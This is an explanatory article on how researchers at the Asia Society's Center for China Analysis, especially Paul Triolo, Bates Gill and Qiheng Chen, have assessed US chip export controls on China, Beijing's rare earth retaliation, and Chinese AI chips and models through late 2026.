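# The Center for China Analysis on US-China technology competition and chip export controls

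## The Center and its first readings of the chip controls, 2022 to 2024

The Center for China Analysis studies China's politics, economy, technology and foreign policy. It is part of the Asia Society Policy Institute, the think tank of the Asia Society, a New York nonprofit that John D. Rockefeller 3rd founded in 1956. Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia, established the Center and is its founding chair. Asia Society (2022) scheduled the launch for October 3 of that year, with Henry Kissinger as keynote speaker. On October 7, the US Commerce Department announced broad limits on the computer chips and chipmaking machines that companies may sell to China. People at the Center have since written about whether those limits hold China back, how Beijing responds, and whether the two governments can still work together on the dangers of AI while they compete.

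Such limits are called export controls. They ban the sale of certain goods or know-how abroad, or require a government license for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces those on chips.

The Center has no official opinion on the chip controls, because Asia Society takes no institutional position on policy and treats the views of its fellows and report authors as solely their own. Bates Gill, an American China scholar, was the Center's first executive director. Lizzi C. Lee, an economist with a doctorate from MIT, leads its work on economics and technology, according to DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Qiheng Chen was an affiliated researcher on technology and economy in early 2024. An earlier biography, ChinaFile's *Qiheng Chen*, lists him as an economic analyst at the consultancy Compass Lexecon, where he worked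 on antitrust cases.

Paul Triolo, the Center's most prolific critic of the controls, is an honorary senior fellow there. His main job is as a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a commercial advisory firm, where he advises technology clients on political and regulatory problems, according to 21st Century China Center's *Paul Triolo*. Before that he spent more than 25 years in the US government, much of it analyzing China's technology, and he started out as an engineer at a chip-testing company. The Wire China's *Paul Triolo* discloses that the firm also works with semiconductor companies. Those companies can lose sales to export controls, which is relevant to Triolo's criticism but not a reason to dismiss it.

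### Why AI depends on advanced chips

A chip is a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, that can carry billions of switches called transistors. Training a large AI model mostly means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times. Developers split this work among thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), which are chips that do many calculations at once. The American company Nvidia is the leading seller of GPUs. People in the field call this processing power compute, and frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, needs the most of it. A state-of-the-art data center in late 2024 might hold 100,000 Nvidia GPUs costing tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

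Memory matters nearly as much. A GPU can only work on data that has reached it, so slow memory leaves an expensive processor idle most of the time. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces this delay by stacking layers of memory and packaging the stack together with the processor. Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher write in CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* that HBM increases bandwidth more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes per second with ordinary memory to 3.35 terabytes per second.

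Very few companies can make any of this. Harithas and Schumacher list the bottlenecks: design software from Synopsys and Cadence, lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, etching and deposition tools from Lam Research and Applied Materials, and high-bandwidth memory from two South Korean firms and one American one. Nearly all of these suppliers are in the United States or allied countries, which gives Washington its leverage.

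### What the three rounds of controls did

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind the first rule three weeks before it came out. He said the United States had used a "sliding scale", under which it was content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. For certain basic technologies, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible", as quoted in *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a legal note published for the American Society of International Law. On a sliding scale, the limit on what China may buy rises as the best chips improve, whereas under a policy of keeping the largest possible lead the limit can stay fixed, so the gap widens with every new generation of chips.

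The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a more specific reason in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It said that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, speed up military planning and decisions, and commit human rights abuses.

Earlier controls had mostly targeted individual companies. The Entity List kept by BIS names foreign organizations, and suppliers need a license to sell them specified US technology. BIS added the telecoms company Huawei to the list in 2019. In 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule to extend the controls on Huawei to goods made abroad with American technology. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses American machines, so it could no longer make chips for Huawei without a license. The October 2022 package applied both tools and added limits that covered all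 of China.

One part dealt with finished AI chips. A chip fell under the rule if it combined high processing power with fast links to other chips, the links being what lets thousands of GPUs work as one machine. Another part dealt with factories. As of October 2022, BIS required a license for items bound for any Chinese plant that made one of the following:

- logic chips, the kind that compute, at 16 or 14 nanometers or below with non-planar transistors;
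- DRAM memory with a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less;
- NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more.

The nanometer figure for logic chips was originally the size of a real feature and is now a label for a manufacturing generation. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area. "Non-planar" transistors stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat, which lets engineers shrink them without losing control of the current. DRAM is a computer's working memory, which loses its data when the power goes off. Its half-pitch is half the distance between neighboring lines in the grid of memory cells, so a smaller half-pitch means a denser chip. NAND flash is long-term storage, as in a phone, and manufacturers add capacity by stacking cells in layers. Triolo later objected to these thresholds.

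BIS applied a "presumption of denial" to license applications for Chinese-owned plants, meaning that applicants should expect refusal. It reviewed applications for foreign-owned plants in China case by case.

The rule also required "US persons", which included companies as well as individuals, to get a license to support advanced chip production in China, including by servicing machines. This requirement had a quick effect. American executives and engineers in the Chinese industry resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other posts, and China's imports of chipmaking equipment were down 40 percent in November 2022, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*.

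Nvidia soon got around the limit on AI chips. The limit covered its A100 and H100, but applied only to chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and link speed. Nvidia therefore cut the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

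The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap a year later with the rules described in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), again stating a military purpose. It dropped link speed as a test and restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on performance density, which is processing power relative to the area of the chip. The density limit was meant to stop sellers from offering several small, efficient chips in place of one large one. BIS also required a license for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, added more types of chipmaking equipment, and narrowed the wording on US persons to avoid side effects.

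With the A800 and H800 now off the market, Nvidia responded with three more chips, the H20, L20 and L2. The Congressional Research Service describes the H20 as an H100 with fewer cores and fast HBM3 memory. That made it weak for training models but good for inference, which is running a model that is already trained. The rules covered processing power but not memory. Washington blocked the H20 in 2025, then allowed its sale again under license.

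In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced controls on high-bandwidth memory, 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and made 140 additions to the Entity List (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). The memory limit is based on speed divided by package area. It allows sales of HBM2, a generation from 2016, under tight conditions and bars everything newer. Under the foreign direct product rule, the limit also applies to South Korean producers because they use American machines. BIS extended that rule to foreign-made chipmaking equipment, including machines that contain just one chip made with US technology. CSIS noted that this could in principle cover all chipmaking equipment made anywhere in the world, though Japan, the Netherlands and some thirty other countries received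 exemptions.

The control did not cover memory already permanently attached to a processor, so the H20 stayed legal and Nvidia did not have to redesign anything this time. Huawei lost its lawful supply of memory for its Ascend chips, which compete with the H20. The control was meant to hurt Chinese AI, and it gave Nvidia an advantage over Huawei, its main Chinese rival.

BIS still described its approach as "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a small number of technologies. But it now listed two objectives, to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare and to impair the growth of a Chinese semiconductor industry that could do without foreign suppliers. The second objective is much broader than keeping certain chips out of weapons and is close to what Sullivan had announced in 2022.

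In December 2024, CSIS judged that the controls had partly worked. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was producing 7-nanometer chips by July 2022 at the latest, before the first rule, and the controls never stopped it. But they did limit its output. SMIC had expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometer wafers a month and was stuck in the low tens of thousands. CSIS also quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said the company's problem was chip bans, not money, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said much the same about DeepSeek. Both men had an interest in the matter, Liang as a frustrated customer and Clark as a competitor, so the wafer counts are better evidence. CSIS also described ways around the controls, including shell companies that bought American equipment, smuggling networks with single deals above $100 million, and a rush to stockpile memory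 in August 2024, four months before the rule that banned it.

### Gill and Lee on whether the controls could succeed

The Center's Gill and Konrad Lee, a junior researcher, had already raised several of these problems in *Can US High-tech Restrictions on China Succeed?* (2023), published in The Diplomat in July 2023. They accepted the official reason for the controls, which was that China's armed forces were shifting toward what Chinese planners call "intelligentized" warfare, the use of AI for military purposes, and that advanced chips were essential to it. They counted some 600 Chinese organizations and individuals on the Entity List, more than 110 of them added under Biden. The December 2024 package would add more names in a day than they had counted under Biden, though some of the new ones were outside China.

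Gill and Lee concluded that export controls alone, and certainly American ones alone, could not hold back Chinese military modernization over time. A listed company could buy through unlisted subsidiaries, or through a shell company that took weeks to set up and could take officials years to find. Many Chinese weapons ran on older chips that anyone could still buy. The controls probably kept China from making advanced chips on a commercial scale, but they did less to stop it from making small numbers for particular military uses. Gill and Lee cited a 2022 Peterson Institute forecast that the controls would weaken China's ability to make advanced chips with military applications until about 2027. Most of that delay of about five years had passed by December 2026.

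The point about scale has held up best. A weapons program may need only a modest number of chips, while a frontier AI developer needs tens of thousands, so SMIC's low output hurts the developer far more. The controls can therefore do real damage to Chinese frontier AI even if they are weak against much of the military use that BIS said they were meant to prevent. Gill and Lee reached roughly the same conclusion. Despite the leaks, they thought restrictions on chips and other dual-use technology probably had the best chance of holding back China's AI sector and the military applications that come with it.

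The warning about subsidiaries held up too. The 2023 rule addressed foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms for AI chips, but as late as September 2025 the Congressional Research Service still described an Entity List that reached only the subsidiaries it named. Remote access, the use of chips in another country's data center over a network, was another gap because it requires no chip export, and it took longer to get attention. Gill and Lee mentioned reports that Washington would stop American firms from leasing AI cloud services to Chinese companies. In October 2023 BIS only asked for public comments on remote access.

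They also expected trouble with allies, especially if the controls spread from chips to fields such as jet engines or navigation. South Korea and Samsung were already pushing back in 2023. The December 2024 rule left South Korea off the list of exempt countries.

### Chen on China's reasons for regulating lightly

Chen looked at the rivalry from the Chinese side in *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, which Asia Society published in February 2024. The paper is mainly about domestic regulation. Chen argued that Beijing wanted to control what the public sees from chatbots, but regulated developers more lightly because it was behind in the technology and feared falling further behind. When regulators finished their Interim Measures for generative AI in July 2023, they exempted research and products not offered to the public, and they dropped a three-month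 deadline for retraining models that had produced banned content.

The same measures encourage companies to share computing resources and to adopt "secure and trustable" chips. Chen also described official support for open-source models, which developers release for anyone to download and adapt. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for instance, had government money to build open language models for commercial use. According to Chen, open models lower the cost of entry for smaller firms and prevent the waste of training many similar large models across the country.

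Chen did not connect these policies to the US chip controls. The connection is plausible, since a country short of processors gains from pooling them and from not training the same model repeatedly. But Beijing would have had reasons to favor sharing and open models even without the controls, and the paper offers no evidence of how much the shortage influenced the policies.

Despite the attention to catching up, Chen concluded that some problems would require international cooperation, including keeping AI capabilities away from malicious actors and ensuring that AI systems act in line with human values. He left the international questions to a paper on global AI governance, which Asia Society's *New Report* (2024) announced as the second of the two-part series.

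## China's retaliation and the case for narrower controls, 2025 to 2026

### Rare earths, Nexperia and the Busan truce

In 2025 China began using its own export controls against the United States on a large scale. On April 4 its commerce ministry began requiring licenses to export seven rare earth elements and magnets that contain them. These metals make small magnets very strong, and carmakers need such magnets for motors and arms makers for missile guidance. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, writes that the disruption threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, China had tried the method on a smaller scale in July 2023, when it required licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

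In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, a Center essay from early 2026, Triolo describes the rare earth licensing as Beijing's response to the chip controls and says it had been in the making since 2022. The April licensing was also a response to the steep new tariffs that President Trump had announced two days before it began.

The next round began on September 30, when BIS published the Affiliates Rule. It extended the restrictions on listed companies to firms at least half owned by them. The rule closed the subsidiary gap that Gill and Lee had pointed out in 2023, but it also affected companies well beyond China. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia's main decisions, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants, and carmakers ran short of parts.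 Triolo blames American controls for the disruption, which he says also hit makers of medical devices.

On October 9 China expanded its licensing. The new measures would have reached goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, a counterpart to the American foreign direct product rule. Three weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a truce:

- The United States lowered tariffs and suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year.
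- China suspended its October controls, resumed buying American soybeans and promised to crack down on the chemicals that go into fentanyl.
- Both governments agreed to hold regular talks on trade and investment.

The April 2025 licensing requirements stayed in place. According to Triolo, each side also pledged to avoid any step the other would see as a major escalation, especially new American chip controls or new Chinese rare earth controls.

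Trump went to Beijing in May 2026. Triolo wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that the main purpose of the summit was to reaffirm the Busan pledge, and that this "did not appear to happen". The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had answered a question about extending the truce with "We'll see about that". Triolo thought that if the matter slipped to the next summit in September, both capitals were probably divided over the terms. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, was more hopeful in the same forum. She thought a new Board of Trade and Board of Investment might make surprise measures less likely.

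The matter was postponed, and the September summit in Washington extended the truce by only two months, to January 10, 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that until then China is suspending a 24 percent tariff on American goods, special port fees, and measures against 27 American firms, and is continuing its waivers for certain critical minerals. China has also delayed stricter checks on some graphite shipments, according to International Business Times' *China Gives US Chipmakers Two-Month Lifeline* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule on hold until the same date.

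Both governments have kept adding restrictions that the truce does not mention. In August 2026 China tightened controls on exports of drone technology to the United States in response to measures by two American agencies, according to *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. In November BIS issued a rule on remote access that requires a license for advanced AI chips going to any data center in the world that provides large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

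The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes an hour of warm talk and a brief hug at the airport. The meeting produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Triolo's reading of the Beijing summit has held up well. In early December the truce was still in force, with five weeks left to run, but in Beijing's view Washington had already broken the understanding behind it.

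### A yard that kept growing

Triolo's essay is the fullest criticism of the controls by anyone at the Center. He first criticizes their scope. Sullivan had promised strict limits on a few technologies, but officials named biotechnology and green technology as national security concerns alongside advanced computing. In Triolo's view, that turned entire supply chains into security matters, including those for drugs, wind turbines and batteries. He also counts more than a thousand Chinese firms BIS has added to the Entity List since 2022, some only distantly connected to finished chips.

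Triolo's argument conflates calling an industry vital to security with restricting its exports. Gregory Allen points out in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that the United States put no export controls on solar cells or electric vehicles. Triolo's argument is stronger for semiconductors, where each round of rules from 2022 to 2024 covered more than the last.

Triolo also objects that nobody properly defined "advanced". When BIS set the limit for logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers in October 2022, the leading manufacturers were already making chips at 7 and 5 nanometers. By early 2026, he writes, Chinese chipmakers were all working beyond the 2022 limits. He also criticizes Washington for changing the limits on AI chips each time Nvidia designed a product to meet them.

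Defenders of the controls have a good answer to part of this criticism, since a policy of seeking the largest possible lead calls for leaving a limit in place as it ages. Washington also had a reason to tighten the rules on AI chips in 2023, because BIS had found that Nvidia's redesigned chips gave China "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as CSIS (2025) recounts. The defenders' case suffers more from the fact that Chinese firms got past the limit on factories, because an old limit can serve its purpose only if firms can't get around it.

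Allies never fully accepted the American approach. Triolo says Japan and South Korea did not agree that ordinary memory chips should fall under such controls. *Balancing the Ledger* describes the same resistance in early 2024, when Japan controlled 23 types of technology without naming China as a country of concern and the Netherlands restricted only a small number of products. Triolo concludes that narrower controls would win more support. Allen argues instead that Washington should close the gaps, because half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. Both could be right, since allies can more easily enforce strict controls on a short list of goods.

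Triolo considers retaliation the most serious consequence. China has copied the American method, including limits on end uses and rules that apply abroad, and he expects this to constrain American policy for a decade. He doubts that Beijing will ever license rare earth magnets for the US military. He quotes a senior Chinese trade official who objected late that October to the prospect of China's rare earths returning inside guided missiles. Triolo regards denying magnets to the US military as arguably a narrower use of export controls than Washington's, because it targets clear military users.

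Washington has kept the Affiliates Rule on hold for more than a year, which suggests that China's leverage works, but the threat did not prevent the remote access rule. A defender of the chip controls could argue that China's ability to cut off magnets for missiles is a reason to build other sources of supply, whatever happens to the controls. Triolo says this will take many years and hundreds of billions of dollars.

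### What the cost studies measured

By August 2024, Triolo had called American toolmakers the "biggest losers" in a podcast interview quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *American Toolmakers Viewed as 'Biggest Losers' in US-China Chip War* (2024). They faced restrictions that their Dutch and Japanese competitors did not. In the essay, he cites two studies and adds that lost sales in China mean less money for research in one of the few fields where American companies still do advanced manufacturing.

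In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) identified American companies that supplied Chinese organizations added to the Entity List and two similar BIS lists. They compared these suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no customers on these lists.

In the weeks around a listing, the suppliers' share prices fell 2.5 percent below what standard market models predicted. The average company lost $857 million in value, which across the 156 companies in the sample gives the study's headline loss of about $130 billion. After the controls, the suppliers' revenue fell 8.6 percent and their employment fell 6.6 percent. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared these customers would resell the goods.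 Within three years, they had not made up for the loss with new customers at home or in friendly countries. The listed Chinese firms did find new suppliers, mostly Chinese ones.

The study is careful, and Triolo, whom the economists thank for comments, is right to take it seriously, but it does not quite support his argument about toolmakers. Its share price data run from 2010 to 2022, so they mainly capture export-control listings of individual organizations before the countrywide chip rules could have much effect. The suppliers come from many industries. The main results do not cover research spending. Capital investment did not fall significantly, which the economists took to mean that the controls had not changed the companies' long-term investment opportunities much.

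The other study deals with toolmakers directly. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, which CSIS published in November 2024, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich examined which kinds of American equipment Chinese factories were replacing, and with whose. They found that buyers were turning to Chinese and third-country suppliers, and warned that the lost revenue threatened America's long-term lead in chipmaking equipment. They recommended limiting further unilateral controls and giving allies reasons to join common ones. Applied Materials, one of the largest American toolmakers, helped pay for the report and would benefit if Washington followed its recommendations.

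Allen, also at CSIS but with funding from the RAND Corporation, reached a different view using the companies' own accounts. Revenue from China at Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. Chinese toolmakers supplied only 9.6 percent of the equipment that factories in China bought in 2023. Allen also argued that tools barred from China would largely go to factories elsewhere. He quoted ASML's finance chief, who said the company plans around world demand for wafers, wherever the factories are.

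These figures undercut the claim that the controls had already crippled American toolmakers by 2024, but they do not rule out later losses. Allen attributed the strong sales mostly to Chinese factories stockpiling equipment before the next round of controls, which reduces sales in later years. He also found that the three companies were supplying more of their Chinese sales from outside the United States, a harm that Triolo leaves out. Their equipment sales to China were 1.6 times the value of US equipment exports there in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. Allen thinks the controls were a likely cause, because they encouraged the companies to build and ship from places such as Singapore and Malaysia.

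### Costs and security

Even if the losses are as large as Triolo says, they would not show that the controls are a mistake, because the purpose was never to help the companies. Allen argues that lost revenue cannot settle a question of security, since a government that stops a firm from selling submarines to a rival also costs that firm money. Crosignani and colleagues say there is no systematic evidence on how the losses compare with possible security gains, and they cite economic models in which a country can be better off restricting exports even when its own firms suffer.

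Triolo answers that the government did no cost-benefit analysis before the October 2022 rules, and that officials still cannot say what the country gained. This is his strongest point, but defenders can at least point out that SMIC's output of 7-nanometer chips stayed at a fraction of what it had planned, which left China with less compute than it would otherwise have had.

For that to improve American security, less compute has to mean weaker Chinese AI, weaker AI has to mean a weaker military, and the difference has to be worth more than the damage from retaliation. There is fair evidence for the first step and little for the others. Triolo stresses that almost all use of AI in China is civilian. He also mentions that leading American AI companies work openly with the US military and intelligence services, which suggests that armed forces expect AI to be useful. To a defender of the controls,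 waiting until a rival has shown a decisive military use of AI would defeat their purpose.

### Three scenarios and a sliding scale

Triolo sees three ways forward. Washington could:

- ban all exports of advanced AI hardware and chipmaking equipment to China;
- allow exports under the existing thresholds;
- adopt a clear sliding scale, with safeguards and more transparency, that follows the industry's progress.

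He wants policymakers to assess how each would affect Chinese AI, American and allied companies, and stability between the two countries. He favors the sliding scale but does not carry out this assessment himself, even though he faults the 2022 rules for lacking it.

BIS rates chips by total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its rating is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. That is more than three times the main limit of 4,800 set by the 2023 rules. Under that fixed threshold, the H200 will be just as far over the limit in ten years, when it is obsolete.

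Triolo gives no formula for a sliding scale, but a simple one might let China buy chips with up to half the performance of the best chip on the market. When the H200 was the best, the limit would have been about 7,900, half its own rating, and it could not have been sold to China. Once Nvidia began selling the B200, a chip from its next generation, Blackwell, with a rating of about 36,000, the limit would have risen to about 18,000 and China could have bought the H200.

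The gap also grows under the fixed limit. The best American chip went from about 3.3 times the legal maximum for China to 7.5 times in a single generation, whereas the sliding scale would keep it at twice the maximum. Supporters of the largest possible lead want the growing gap, but Triolo thinks it mostly gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. President Trump moved toward Triolo's position in December 2025, when he approved licensed sales of the H200.

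Triolo suggests raising the threshold for cutting-edge AI chips to Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, or even to Feynman, which Nvidia plans for 2028. He would also move the threshold for factories from 16/14 nanometers to 3 or 2. The factory proposal is riskier. Triolo says the H200 is made on a 5-nanometer process, so the new threshold would let China buy equipment to make chips of that class at home. Selling China a batch of H200s gives it a fixed amount of compute, but selling it the equipment would give it a supply of chips that Washington could no longer cut off.

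He also wants a standing panel of industry experts to advise on rule changes, regular reviews of the thresholds and their economic effects, and better coordination among US agencies. He would focus enforcement on the newest hardware and stop pursuing smuggled older chips, including the H200, which he counts as older. The case for regular review is strong, because a 3-nanometer threshold will become outdated as the old one did. The panel would need members who do not sell to China, because otherwise companies would be advising on limits to their own sales.

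Triolo would lift all controls on memory chips and reconsider the Entity List status of YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory. Memory is easier to make than advanced logic and does not need the most advanced lithography, so he thinks the controls mainly gave Chinese toolmakers a chance to learn. They also held back production in China, including at plants owned by Samsung and SK Hynix, while AI data centers were driving demand to record levels. Allen, however, credits earlier controls with reversing some of China's progress in flash memory. Lifting all the controls would also give Huawei access to the high-bandwidth memory it needs for its AI chips, so Triolo's case is much stronger for the flash memory used in phones than for high-bandwidth memory.

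BIS has since gone in the other direction. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule removes most of an unenforced Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing but sets a new fixed threshold. A data center needs licensed chips if it provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That equals about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, and each new generation will reach the limit with fewer chips unless BIS raises it.

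## China's own chips and its frontier AI, 2025 to December 2026

### How a ban can help Chinese toolmakers

Triolo argues that the controls have sped up the self-sufficiency Washington wanted to hinder, and his complaint that fixed limits give Chinese chipmakers a protected market is part of that argument. Any new toolmaker has trouble finding its first customers, because a chip factory loses money whenever a machine ruins wafers and so prefers machines that have already worked elsewhere. Without customers, a toolmaker can't prove or improve its machines. Once Washington bars a factory from buying American machines, the factory has to try Chinese ones and help fix their faults. Triolo calls such factories incubators for Chinese toolmakers.

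This is also why he objects to the controls on memory chips. Chinese toolmakers could start with memory, which is easier, and then apply what they learned to logic chips. Logic depends more on lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns with light, and that is where Chinese toolmakers are weakest.

His best example is YMTC, the flash memory maker, whose response to the controls he described in *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, published in American Affairs in November 2024. After BIS put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, the company began a series of code-named projects to take American machines off its production lines and eventually use only Chinese ones. It worked especially closely with the Chinese toolmaker Naura to replace equipment from Lam Research and Applied Materials. Huawei had made a similar effort after it lost access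 to TSMC in 2020, setting up a manufacturing subsidiary, investing in chip factories and recruiting teams of equipment engineers.

The usual reply to the argument that export controls speed up China's chip development is that China would have developed its own chips anyway. Beijing created its national chip investment fund, the "Big Fund", in 2014, eight years before the first countrywide US chip export rule. Emily Weinstein made this point to NPR, in remarks that CSET, a Georgetown University research center, reproduced. She said she would never advise Washington to drop a policy for fear of speeding up Chinese efforts, because China was "already moving full speed ahead" and the most Washington could hope for was to slow it down.

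The two sides are partly talking about different actors, the Chinese government and Chinese factories. Even if the government pushes hard for Chinese equipment, factories can keep buying American machines because they are better. Chinese toolmakers still had less than a tenth of their home market in 2023, by Gregory Allen's count. The controls probably changed the factories' incentives more than Beijing's. YMTC began switching from American machines after the US put it on an export control list, and a 2014 policy does not explain that timing well. The New York Fed economists found that Chinese firms on such lists replaced American suppliers mostly with Chinese ones.

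Comparing types of machine could help identify the cause. If Chinese tools have gained market share fastest in the categories and factories that Washington restricted, the controls probably drove the change. If they have gained just as fast in ordinary machines for older chips, which Chinese factories can still import, subsidies and Beijing's general push are the more likely cause. Triolo does not make this comparison in either article.

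A faster switch to Chinese machines also does not necessarily give China more or better chips. In a Council on Foreign Relations discussion of the chip war, Chris McGuire said China had been much less successful at making advanced chips at home than at making electric vehicles. Washington never put export controls on electric vehicles, so Chinese industry can clearly catch up without export controls to push it. But McGuire also calls advanced chips the hardest thing in the world to make, which may explain most of the difference.

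### What Chinese AI chips can do

Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Huawei's September 2025 roadmap listed its chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is half the speed of Nvidia's H200 and less than a quarter that of the B200.

At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei brought the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by nine months and presented a design for linking a million processors. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the company also admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand, and that some of the announced numbers have yet to be backed by a datasheet. Huawei wants Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). This depends on software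 as much as hardware, because developers in China and elsewhere have long written their programs for Nvidia's CUDA platform.

Chip output is harder to estimate. In late 2024 Triolo estimated in American Affairs that Huawei could get roughly one million Ascend chips a year, after the share of usable chips rose from about 20 to 40 percent. He warned that reliable information was getting scarcer because China's semiconductor association had told people in the industry to stop sharing technical details.

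Triolo described two bottlenecks, lithography and high-bandwidth memory. SMIC has to make its best chips with older lithography machines, and most industry observers thought it could get no further than 5 nanometers with them. CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM, was far from producing the newer generations of high-bandwidth memory, and BIS was about to cut off foreign supplies. Triolo concluded that Chinese chipmakers seemed unlikely to catch up with the rest of the world, partly because of the "heavy controls". He gives the controls less credit in his 2026 essay, where he asks what, if anything, they have slowed.

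Forecasts of market share look better for Huawei. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports that Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon are set to dominate sales of AI chips for Chinese servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who expect Chinese chips to reach that share. But a rising share is poor evidence of progress when both governments are keeping foreign chips out. Suppose China buys 500,000 Chinese chips and 500,000 foreign ones in one year, then the same number of Chinese chips but only 50,000 foreign ones the next. The Chinese share would rise from 50 to 91 percent even though the country bought 45 percent fewer chips overall.

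### Why Chinese models kept improving

Triolo's other main argument is that Chinese AI has advanced despite the controls. He points to a steady stream of better models from Chinese developers, which companies in the United States and elsewhere now use, and credits several ways of getting more out of limited hardware.

A mixture-of-experts model consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word it processes. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, might use 50 billion of them at a time, which cuts the arithmetic to about a twentieth. Low-precision computing stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory they take up and lets most AI chips do about twice as many operations per second, but adds some rounding error.

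Chinese firms can also use weaker chips in larger numbers. On paper, two Ascend 950s match one H200 in raw speed. But the pair needs more electricity and more links between chips, and Huawei is already short of chips.

Finally, Beijing's "AI+" plan aims to bring AI into 90 percent of the economy by 2030, and Triolo argues that "good enough" models running on older chips will suffice for much of that. This is a reasonable point about economic growth, but it matters less to American officials who worry about the most capable models.

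American developers can use the same design and low-precision arithmetic on more chips, so these methods do not remove the American advantage in compute. Even so, the best released Chinese models were only some months behind the best released American ones in December 2026. The real gap was probably wider, because American labs had stronger models they had not released.

A gap of months is impressive for an industry under four years of controls, and it supports Triolo's argument. But Chinese developers got there partly with Nvidia chips. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which was legal when Nvidia designed it. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS was studying how Chinese firms legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries, after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice. China Telecom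 did announce in 2024 that it had trained a trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips, but Triolo could not establish the size of its cluster or the length of the training. Much of the progress he describes as happening despite the controls may have depended on gaps in them.

### The H20, the H200 and Beijing's two camps

Washington had allowed sales of the H20 since October 2023. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the chip now needed a license and that applicants should expect to be refused. Triolo dates Trump's reversal to May, which seems too early, because Nvidia announced only in mid-July that the government would grant licenses. By August the deal gave the US government a share of the revenue. *A look at the deal to allow Nvidia chip sales to China*, a radio interview by Martin (2025), discusses this arrangement.

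Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying. Triolo attributes this to American officials' talk of keeping Chinese developers "addicted" to US technology. The insult can't have been the whole reason, because his own article in American Affairs reports that Chinese officials were already advising firms against the H20 in September 2024, when the chip was freely on sale.

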